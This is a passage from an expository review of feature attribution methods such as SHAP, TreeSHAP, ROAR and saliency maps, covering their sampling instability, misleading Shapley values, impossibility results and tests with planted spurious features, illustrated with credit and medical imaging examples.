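Ten features form 1,024 groups, but thirty form more than a billion, so the software usually samples them. The sampling error comes from interactions between features. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on KernelSHAP sampling, explains that if every feature adds a fixed amount whatever else is known, the regression is exact once the sample contains enough different groups. *PolySHAP* (2026) recommends a newer scheme that makes every group size equally likely and gives better estimates than the original weights. Better sampling does not affect the second source of error, the choice of background rows.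 Standard KernelSHAP uses these rows to fill in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, so it computes marginal values.

TreeSHAP is a faster method for decision trees. One of its two modes, called interventional, computes marginal values exactly for a given set of background rows. A mixture of the applicant and one background row reaches a leaf only if each feature on the path comes from whichever of the two satisfies the condition there. This all-or-nothing rule has a simple formula for its Shapley values, so the algorithm can add them up across leaves and rows without trying every group of features, as *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains. The running time grows with the number of background rows, and according to Liu and colleagues the software uses at most 100.

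The path-dependent mode needs no background rows, and the popular tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM use it. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Two trees that compute the same function can therefore get different scores.

In the 4-point penalty example, suppose that 40 of 100 training applicants have both a short history and high utilisation, 40 have neither, 10 have only a short history, and 10 have only high utilisation. One tree checks history first and the other checks utilisation first, but both output 4 for applicants with both problems and 0 for everyone else. For an applicant with both problems, v in the first tree is 1.6 with nothing known, 4 × 40/50 = 3.2 with history known, 4 × 50/100 = 2 with utilisation known, and 4 with both known. History therefore scores ½ × (3.2 − 1.6) + ½ × (4 −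 2) = 1.8.

| Method | Short history | High utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, history checked first | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Path-dependent, utilisation checked first | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Marginal, either tree | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If a refusal letter had room for only one reason, swapping the order of two questions in the tree would change the reason given without changing any decision. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives a similar pair of trees whose feature rankings differ. Liu and colleagues prove that when features are related, these scores may not converge to the marginal values even with unlimited data. A lender with a tree model should therefore check which mode its software uses.

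DeepSHAP is a fast approximation for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, but computes Shapley values for each small component of the network and combines them layer by layer, so the scores can depend on how developers arrange the calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product x₁x₂x₃, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, where the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, DeepSHAP gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, it gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

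### How much the scores change between runs

KernelSHAP commonly draws about 100 background rows at random, so a second run on the same applicant can give different scores. For example, a linear model might have two independent features, each with a coefficient and standard deviation of 1, and true scores of 1.5 and 1.4. With 100 rows, each score has a standard error of 0.1, and about a quarter of runs would rank them in the wrong order. With 1,600 rows, the standard error falls to 0.025, and almost no runs would get the order wrong.

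Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP's feature rankings vary between runs on real datasets. They explained each case five times with the same trained model, drawing 100 new background rows each time. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. The software could evaluate all 1,024 groups of features rather than a sample, so the differences probably came from the choice of background rows. Picking more representative rows reduced the figure only to 32.0%.

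The top feature varied much less between runs on two small datasets, one on German loans and one on diabetes. The feature with the highest average score ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs, compared with 70.2% on Give Me Some Credit. But for one refused applicant in the German data, two runs gave entirely different top three features. One run named the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the other named savings, checking account status and credit history.

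Developers could easily miss changes in the rankings, because even when they occurred, the numerical distance between two runs' scores almost never exceeded the level that Hwang and colleagues expected from random variation. A small error is enough to reorder features whose scores are close together. Some of the model's most confident predictions also had unstable rankings, so a lender can't assume that clear-cut decisions have stable explanations.

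Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. One run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower, so five runs for one refusal letter would take under a minute. Fixing the random seed would take less computing time, but it would reproduce the same ranking, which may be unrepresentative.

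Stable scores can also be wrong for the intended comparison. Some developers replace the background data with a few cluster centres computed by the K-means algorithm, which made the scores much more stable in Hwang and colleagues' tests. They then compared the top three features with those obtained from the full training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the difference exceeded the level set by mild random reshuffling in 89% of comparisons with K-means, but in only 6% with random rows. The cluster centres describe a different population, so the scores are consistent but measured against a different baseline from the intended one.

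Whether using more rows is worth the extra computation depends on the model and data. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), an engineering study of a cement-like material, tried 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows and found negligible differences between the last two. This suggests that 150 rows were enough for the study's own models, which had 7 to 23 features, but it is little evidence of how many rows a credit model with several nearly tied reasons would need.

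Another option is to choose background rows that resemble the case. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) did this for models that detect unusual electricity use. The variability of KernelSHAP scores fell by 35.7% for a medical clinic, but for a retail store only one of the explanation methods improved by a statistically significant amount. Choosing similar rows also changes what the case is compared with. If everyone in the background data has high utilisation, as in the credit example, an applicant's own high utilisation gets a score of zero, even though the penalty depends on it.

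## Where exact Shapley values misdescribe a decision

A lender with enough computing time could remove the sampling error from its SHAP values. The exact values could still mislead its staff and applicants, because a Shapley value is an average that includes the model's outputs for people quite unlike the applicant.

### A score of zero for the feature that fixes the output

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows the problem with a two-feature model. A credit model with the same structure could calculate a risk score from whether the applicant has a guarantor (x₁) and savings (x₂). It outputs 1 for everyone with a guarantor. Without a guarantor, it outputs 4 for an applicant with no savings and 0 for an applicant with savings. If all four combinations are equally common, the features are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree.

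An applicant with both a guarantor and savings has a risk score of 1. The guarantor alone determines this score, since it would be 1 with or without the savings.

| Known features | Average output v |
|---|---|
| None | (1 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 1.5 |
| Guarantor | 1 |
| Savings | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½ × (1 − 1.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0

φ₂ = ½ × (0.5 − 1.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −0.5

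This applicant's risk score would stay at 1 if the savings disappeared but change to 0 if the guarantor withdrew. From the exact Shapley values, however, a reader would conclude that the savings lowered the score and that the guarantor made no difference.

The guarantor's zero comes from two effects that cancel. Learning about the guarantor first lowers the expected score by 0.5, and learning about the guarantor second raises it by 0.5. If the model gave applicants with neither feature a score of a instead of 4, the Shapley values would be

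φ₁ = 1/2 − a/8, φ₂ = −a/8

The guarantor's score is exactly zero only when a is 4, but savings rank above the guarantor whenever a is above 2. Changing a doesn't affect the decision for anyone who has a guarantor, but it does change the explanation they receive.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) build a general criticism from examples like this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of feature values sufficient if fixing those values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any value makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. For the applicant above, the only minimal sufficient set contains just the guarantor, so savings are irrelevant.

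The same features count as relevant if we ask what would change the output. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values could be changed to alter the output.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that irrelevant features should score zero and relevant features should not. Exact Shapley values can break both rules, even for models that only answer yes or no. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a classifier with four yes-or-no features whose Shapley values for one input are −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0. The third feature is irrelevant and the fourth is relevant. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that the problem also occurs in a continuous model with a limit on how steeply its output can change, where the feature that fixes the output scores zero.

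To find out how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features.

| Problem | Functions with at least one affected input |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |

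These are shares of functions, each of which has 16 inputs. The share of individual decisions is much smaller. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for about 10% of the roughly one million inputs.

The problem was more common in small decision trees trained on six benchmark datasets. Huang and Marques-Silva found a wrongly ranked irrelevant feature for 31% of the 3,200 inputs, with rates ranging from 3.1% to 59.4% across the datasets. For a quarter of the inputs in one dataset, at least two of the top three features were irrelevant. No relevant feature had a Shapley value of zero in any of these trees.

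These results are hard to apply to a bank or hospital. The trees had only six to ten features, and the calculations treated every combination of values as equally likely, whereas real applicants and patients cluster in a few common combinations. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that misleading cases exist for any number of features above two or three, depending on the problem. Larger models can therefore have them too, but the proof does not show how often they occur in practice.

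### Expected change and sufficiency

A defender of SHAP could reply that it measures how far each feature moves the expected output, not whether the feature determines the output. Kumar and colleagues describe SHAP values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the model's average output. Savings deserve a nonzero score in that answer because someone who knew nothing about the applicant would expect a risk score of 1.5, and learning about the savings would lower this to 0.5. The score doesn't violate the dummy axiom either, because savings affect the output for applicants without a guarantor.

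Relevance also has weaknesses as a standard. If the guarantor might withdraw, the savings would decide whether the applicant's score became 0 or 4, yet they count as irrelevant, just like a feature the model ignores. Also, changing a relevant feature alone may not affect the output. In one of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples, a model copies its second feature when the first is 1 and its third when the first is 0. When all three are 1, the first feature is relevant because fixing it and the second guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is zero. If only the first feature changed, the model would copy the third and still output 1, so someone asking about that change would find the zero correct.

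The reply defends the calculation but not the way people usually read the scores. Earlier work on Shapley explanations stated that a feature with no influence on a prediction would score zero. Readers naturally reverse this and infer that a feature with a score of zero had no influence, but the guarantor scored zero and did have influence. Savings had a large score but made no difference to this applicant, so a large score doesn't show that a feature mattered to the decision. Anyone with access to the model can check both counterexamples by changing one feature and running the model again, so they hold whether or not one accepts relevance as the right standard.

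### Repairing the scores with another value function

Huang and Marques-Silva at first directed their criticism at Shapley values in general. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argued that the rankings could not be trusted as measures of importance. A year later, with Létoffé, they blamed only the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same view and keeps Shapley's rule while replacing the average output with a test of sufficiency:

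v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise

For the applicant with a guarantor and savings, v is 1 whenever the guarantor is known and 0 otherwise, so the guarantor now scores 1 and savings score 0. Political scientists use the same calculation, the Shapley-Shubik index, to measure how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

With this value function, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. These feature scores also no longer depend on the risk score for people without a guarantor, so changing the 4 to 10 would not change this applicant's explanation.

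However, the new scores are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also always add up to 1, so they do not split the applicant's points among the features.

Scores based on which features guarantee the output can also do worse than SHAP on very simple models. Suppose a risk score adds 3 points for a past delinquency and 0.1 for a recent inquiry, and the applicant has both. Only the two features together guarantee a score of exactly 3.1, so each gets half the credit. SHAP would give the delinquency 1.5 and the inquiry 0.05 if each feature were present in half of the background data and independent of the other. Létoffé and colleagues allow outputs within a chosen tolerance to count as the same. With a tolerance of 0.5, the delinquency scores 1 and the inquiry scores 0, so the explanation depends on the tolerance someone chooses.

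Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new scores is NP-hard for some classifiers that have fast algorithms for ordinary SHAP values, so no algorithm is likely to compute the new scores quickly in every case. They also propose a value function that takes less computation, the probability that the output stays the same when the features in S are fixed. It removed every wrong ranking they had found in six small decision trees, but it does not guarantee correct rankings for yes-or-no classifiers.

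For complex models, the nuSHAP software checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. If the sample consists of ordinary records and nobody else in it shares any of the applicant's exact values, every feature gets the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with conditional SHAP.

Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared the top features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which overstates the disagreement on the smaller datasets. The low overlap on the other datasets shows that the choice of value function matters a great deal in practice, but not that SHAP's ranking is wrong, because the two methods measure different things.

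### Interactions and the additivity axiom

Kumar and colleagues trace another limitation to the additivity axiom. Without it, the other axioms would allow a rule that gives zero to features that add nothing and divides the total equally among the rest. Such a rule would be useless for a linear model, because a feature with a large effect would score the same as one with a small effect. Additivity prevents this and produces scores that make sense for linear models.

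They make much less sense for a model that multiplies its features:

f(x) = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_d

Suppose a model f multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero, as is usual after developers standardise their data. If even one feature is unknown, the expected product is zero. So v(S), the expected output when only the features in group S are known, is zero for every group except the full one, and every feature gets the same score, f(x)/d.

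If a model multiplies two features, x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, its output is 1, and with a baseline of zero each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Raising x₁ by 1 would increase the output to only 1.1, but raising x₂ by 1 would increase it to 11. Equal scores are a defensible way to divide the credit, since the output needs both features, but they don't help someone decide which feature to change.

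Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient", and they doubt that adding two games together means much for an explanation. This seems too harsh for ensembles. When a model's output is the sum of many trees, a feature's score can reasonably be the sum of its scores in each tree, and TreeSHAP relies on this. But additivity is no reason to expect useful scores when features interact within a tree.

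### The question people meant to ask

People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Kumar and colleagues point out that SHAP compares the output with an average that may not correspond to any real case. In the guarantor example, the average risk score is 1.5, which the model never gives anyone. A refused applicant is more likely to ask why the lender didn't approve them than why their score differs from 1.5.

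Choosing an approved applicant as the baseline brings SHAP closer to this question. But SHAP averages many contributions for each feature, and only one of them is the effect of changing that feature alone to the approved applicant's value. With ten features, this contribution has a weight of one tenth. The others measure the feature's effect when some of the applicant's other features also take the approved applicant's values.

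People also tend to explain an outcome by citing only some of its causes. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example in which a species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues object that Shapley's rule divides the credit among all three causes. But if the baseline is a beetle that has neither mutation and lives at another temperature, the temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6, so the ranking still matches people's preference in this case.

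A single feature is enough to show that a score is not advice. Kumar and colleagues consider the model

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value of x is 2. Since x is above average and its score is positive, the person might try to increase x further. But 2 is the model's highest possible output, and raising x to 2 would lower it to 1.

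Answering causal questions requires information that the model doesn't contain. One proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. Suppose two features always have the same value and conditional SHAP gives them 1 point each. The asymmetric method gives 2 points to whichever feature the analyst believes is the cause and 0 to the other. Kumar and colleagues regard this dependence on prior knowledge as a significant limitation, but it may be unavoidable, because the model's outputs are the same whichever feature is the cause.

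Data scientists, like patients and applicants, can misread SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which many data scientists misunderstood what the values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Someone who wants to hide discrimination can also make a biased model produce attributions that look harmless.

### Why attributions cannot guarantee local behaviour

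Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result about what a reader can infer from the scores of any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. Under their definition of linearity, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

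Three models with income as their only feature illustrate the main idea. The applicant earns 50,000, and the baseline person earns 20,000. For each model, completeness requires income's score to equal the output at 50,000 minus the output at 20,000.

| Model | Output at 20,000 | Output at 50,000 | Effect of earning slightly more than 50,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | Output rises | 0.2 |
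| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | Output falls | 0.2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | Output rises | −0.3 |

Income has the same score in models A and B, although a raise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Models A and C behave identically near 50,000, but their income scores have opposite signs. The score depends on the model's output at 20,000, which gives no information about what a small raise would do.

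Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, they construct a model that has both. The proof needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

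Now suppose a user has to decide from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls as income increases. The user's rule may involve chance. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all rising models, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all falling models. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip is right half the time for both rising and falling models, and no rule can guarantee better than that for both. A rule that is right at least 90% of the time for every falling model must be wrong at least 90% of the time for some rising model. The same limit applies to judging whether the model responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

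This result covers only the worst case. SHAP could still do better than guessing on the models that lenders and hospitals train, which may be much simpler than the worst-case network in their class. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. For a family of simple one-feature models with a random coefficient, they prove that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

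They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They checked these predictions by changing the feature and running the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

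The image results concern single pixels, so they are less relevant to radiologists, who ask about whole regions. The results for tabular data are more worrying for lenders, because one of the datasets concerned credit approval and the questions were close to what an applicant would ask to learn what to change.

When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rank them differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two versions of a credit model rely on different features from such a pair, a ranking that is faithful to each version has to change when the lender switches versions. Averaging the attributions of many models makes the scores more stable, but it no longer ranks the two features against each other.

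### What the theorem leaves possible

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to linear models, where all the common methods recover the effect of changing a feature. It also does not apply to the gradient, which is not a complete method. The gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, but it can fail for larger changes.

The most general solution is to put the question to the model directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that runs the model on n random values in this range. It never reports an effect that isn't there, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

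1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The impossibility result for SHAP and integrated gradients still holds under the same limit on steepness.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect more than 90% of the time. This is feasible for a hospital that suspects a particular watermark, but not for one that wants to search every combination of pixels in an X-ray. A lender's task is easier because its models have far fewer features and an applicant's question usually concerns only one or two of them. If an applicant asks whether paying off a card would have led to approval, the lender can change that entry and run the model again.

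## Tests that remove inputs or plant a known reason

Researchers can also check an attribution by rerunning the model on altered inputs. Binder and colleagues' occlusion test, one of a group called removal tests, did this by hiding patches of an image.

### Hiding the regions that scored highest

Shanklin and colleagues compare several removal tests on an artificial model with four features, which can stand for four regions of a chest X-ray. With every region visible, the pneumonia score is 20. Hiding one region at a time lowers it by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. Suppose a saliency map gives each region a score equal to its drop.

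A deletion test hides the regions from highest score to lowest and runs the model after each step. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the regions in the same order.

| Step | Visible in the deletion test | Model's score | Visible in the insertion test | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 20 | none | 0 |
| 1 | B, C, D | 8 | A | 0 |
| 2 | C, D | 6 | A, B | 1 |
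| 3 | D | 0 | A, B, C | 19 |
| 4 | none | 0 | A, B, C, D | 20 |

If the map is good, the score should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion. Researchers often summarise the deletion curve by the average drop,

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ (s(x) − s(x without its top k features)), with k running from 0 to L

where s is the model's score and L is the number of steps. The drops here are 0, 12, 14, 20 and 20, so the average is 13.2. The average score along the insertion curve is 8.

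Two other tests look at a single set of features R, such as the top two:

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness means that the output depended on R. For sufficiency, a lower value is better, because it means that R alone was nearly enough to produce the output. Hiding A and B lowers the score from 20 to 6, so their comprehensiveness is 14. Keeping only A and B lowers it to 1, so their sufficiency is a poor 19. The two regions matter a lot when the others are visible, but they can't produce the diagnosis on their own.

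Infidelity treats the attribution as a set of numerical predictions:

Infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change subtracted from the input, and φ·I is the drop in output that the scores φ predict for it. If each change hides one region, the map above predicts every drop exactly, so its infidelity is zero. The same is true of any map made by hiding one region at a time and recording the drops, however badly it describes combinations of regions.

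### Unnatural inputs and retraining

All these tests are hard to interpret because the classifier was not trained on X-rays with grey squares in them. Its score may fall because the hidden patch mattered or because the altered image is unlike the training images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, where it reached 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network, trained from scratch on images altered in the same way, reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network couldn't use it in that form.

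Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), therefore retrains the network. It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces a chosen share of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. Hooker and colleagues also tried the worst possible ranking, with the uninformative features first, on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but after retraining it held steady until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) had been removed.

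The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after the removal of 90% of the pixels, averaged over five retrained networks. Lower is better.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

Three popular methods did worse than chance. Guided backpropagation was the worst of the three, although it had beaten the gradient methods when Binder and colleagues hid patches without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than all the other methods. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

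The poor result is partly due to how the ranking handled negative scores. It put pixels with large negative scores at the bottom, which treated strong evidence against a class as the least important part of the image. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, so that only size counted, the three methods went from worse than random to only slightly better.

### What retraining costs

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the network that the map explained. Suppose an X-ray classifier relied on a metal marker. If the marker were removed and the classifier retrained, the new classifier would learn to use the shadow in the lung instead. Accuracy would hardly fall, so a faithful map of the first classifier would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a good ranking, and they remove pixels in several stages partly to detect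 when the last redundant copy is gone. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes more generally that ROAR mostly indicates how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset. This is useful to know, but a hospital checking its own classifier needs to know whether the map shows the features that classifier uses.

ROAR also favours blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps in ways that used neither the model nor the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model f. If M is the original map and M′ the processed one,

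I(M′; f) ≤ I(M; f)

where I measures shared information. Yet it often improved the ROAR score, and across three image datasets blurrier maps tended to score better. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in ROAD, a later variant of the test.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an earlier result consistent with this, from running ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. With DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone, while Grad-CAM's smooth maps did well. The study's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM but matched it once the researchers smoothed its maps. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered holes from their surroundings but not a large solid one. SmoothGrad-Squared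 and VarGrad, which scored best in the table above, also tended to remove whole objects, so some of their lead may have come from the shape of the holes.

### Planting the reason

A deeper problem with removal tests is that nobody knows which inputs the model actually used. An expert's outline of the diseased area doesn't settle this, since the model may have used something else. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* compared maps from 11 image models with outlines of diseased areas and animals, and found cases where an accurate model's maps had almost no overlap with the outlines.

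Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the reason themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a set of training photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds, and a faithful map should highlight them.

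Most of the methods produced maps that highlighted the background. Compared with an ideal map that put all the relevance there, 13 of the 15 methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70, while random maps scored almost zero. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored only 0.06 and 0.08, although they had done best on ROAR. A second standard weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background. Against this standard, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad scored highest. The second standard is partly circular, because it compares each method partly with its own output. But unlike the ideal map, it allows for the possibility that the classifier used only parts of the sky.

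Other planted faults were harder to detect from the maps. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, maps for the mislabelled images looked much like maps from a model trained with the correct labels, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.73 to 0.99.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier, and to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend it. For a sound model, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3 respectively. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something they hadn't expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected the models with wrong labels much more firmly, but they relied on the predictions rather than the maps, since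 they could see when a breed was wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may behave differently on tasks where they can't check the answer. People reading a classifier's output on an unfamiliar scan usually can't.

### When nobody knows what to look for

The researchers in the bird experiment knew where to look, but a hospital usually doesn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested that situation. The researchers added a hospital's tag to every training image from the youngest group, then trained networks to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays. In other versions, they planted stripes or a blurred background instead. They counted a model as relying on the planted feature only if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class it was linked to. They counted a model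 as sound only if this figure was below 10% for every feature and class.

Three comparisons, all using SSIM, show what an engineer could learn from the maps for the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective model, tagged X-ray: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model, tagged X-ray: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
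| Untagged X-ray: similarity between the defective and sound models' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that if the engineer already suspects the tag and looks at a tagged X-ray, the map will highlight it. But the second row is not much lower, so the map also highlights the tag when the model ignores it. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag but also raised the most false alarms. No method worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

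Adebayo and colleagues take the third row as evidence that maps of ordinary X-rays give no warning. That conclusion seems right, even though most of the maps from the two models did differ, since by their own rule of thumb values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity. Two separately trained networks can produce different maps without either having a fault, and an engineer has no sound model to compare with anyway. A map of an untagged X-ray also can't highlight a tag that isn't there.

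In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible spurious features but not the other. The table gives the median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
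| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad maps made people more doubtful about the defective model, but only as far as the middle of the scale. The only group that leaned towards rejecting it had been warned and was using TCAV. This method measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user has named in advance, so the user must already know what to suspect.

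*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score any explainer on how well it detects spurious features that the user doesn't know about and argues, more optimistically, that some explainers may succeed. But people may not notice a measurable signal in the maps, and the 200 participants mostly didn't act on what they saw.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by adding an emotional clause to a neutral sentence or deleting the one emotional word from a sentence. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is a feature that ideally stands for one recognisable pattern. They then checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features that had changed.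 After an insertion, a changed feature outscored an unchanged one 79% of the time. After a deletion, the figure was 52%, about the same as guessing. If the same is true of X-rays, an attribution would help least when a diagnosis depends on something missing from the image, such as the lung markings in a collapsed lung.

### When explainers disagree

When no reason has been planted, developers often run several methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried most when methods picked different top features, ranked features in different orders or gave the same feature opposite signs. Nearly all of them ignored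 differences in the size of the scores, because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

One of the measures Krishna and colleagues built from these interviews is the share of top features that two explanations a and b have in common:

Feature agreement = |top k of a ∩ top k of b| / k

Agreement between two lists needs to be compared with chance. If a credit model has ten features and each list names five, two random lists will share half of their entries on average.

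Krishna and colleagues also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and thought the prediction could be trusted only with the first. The interviewee was judging plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a badly trained model might really have counted bankruptcy in the applicant's favour.

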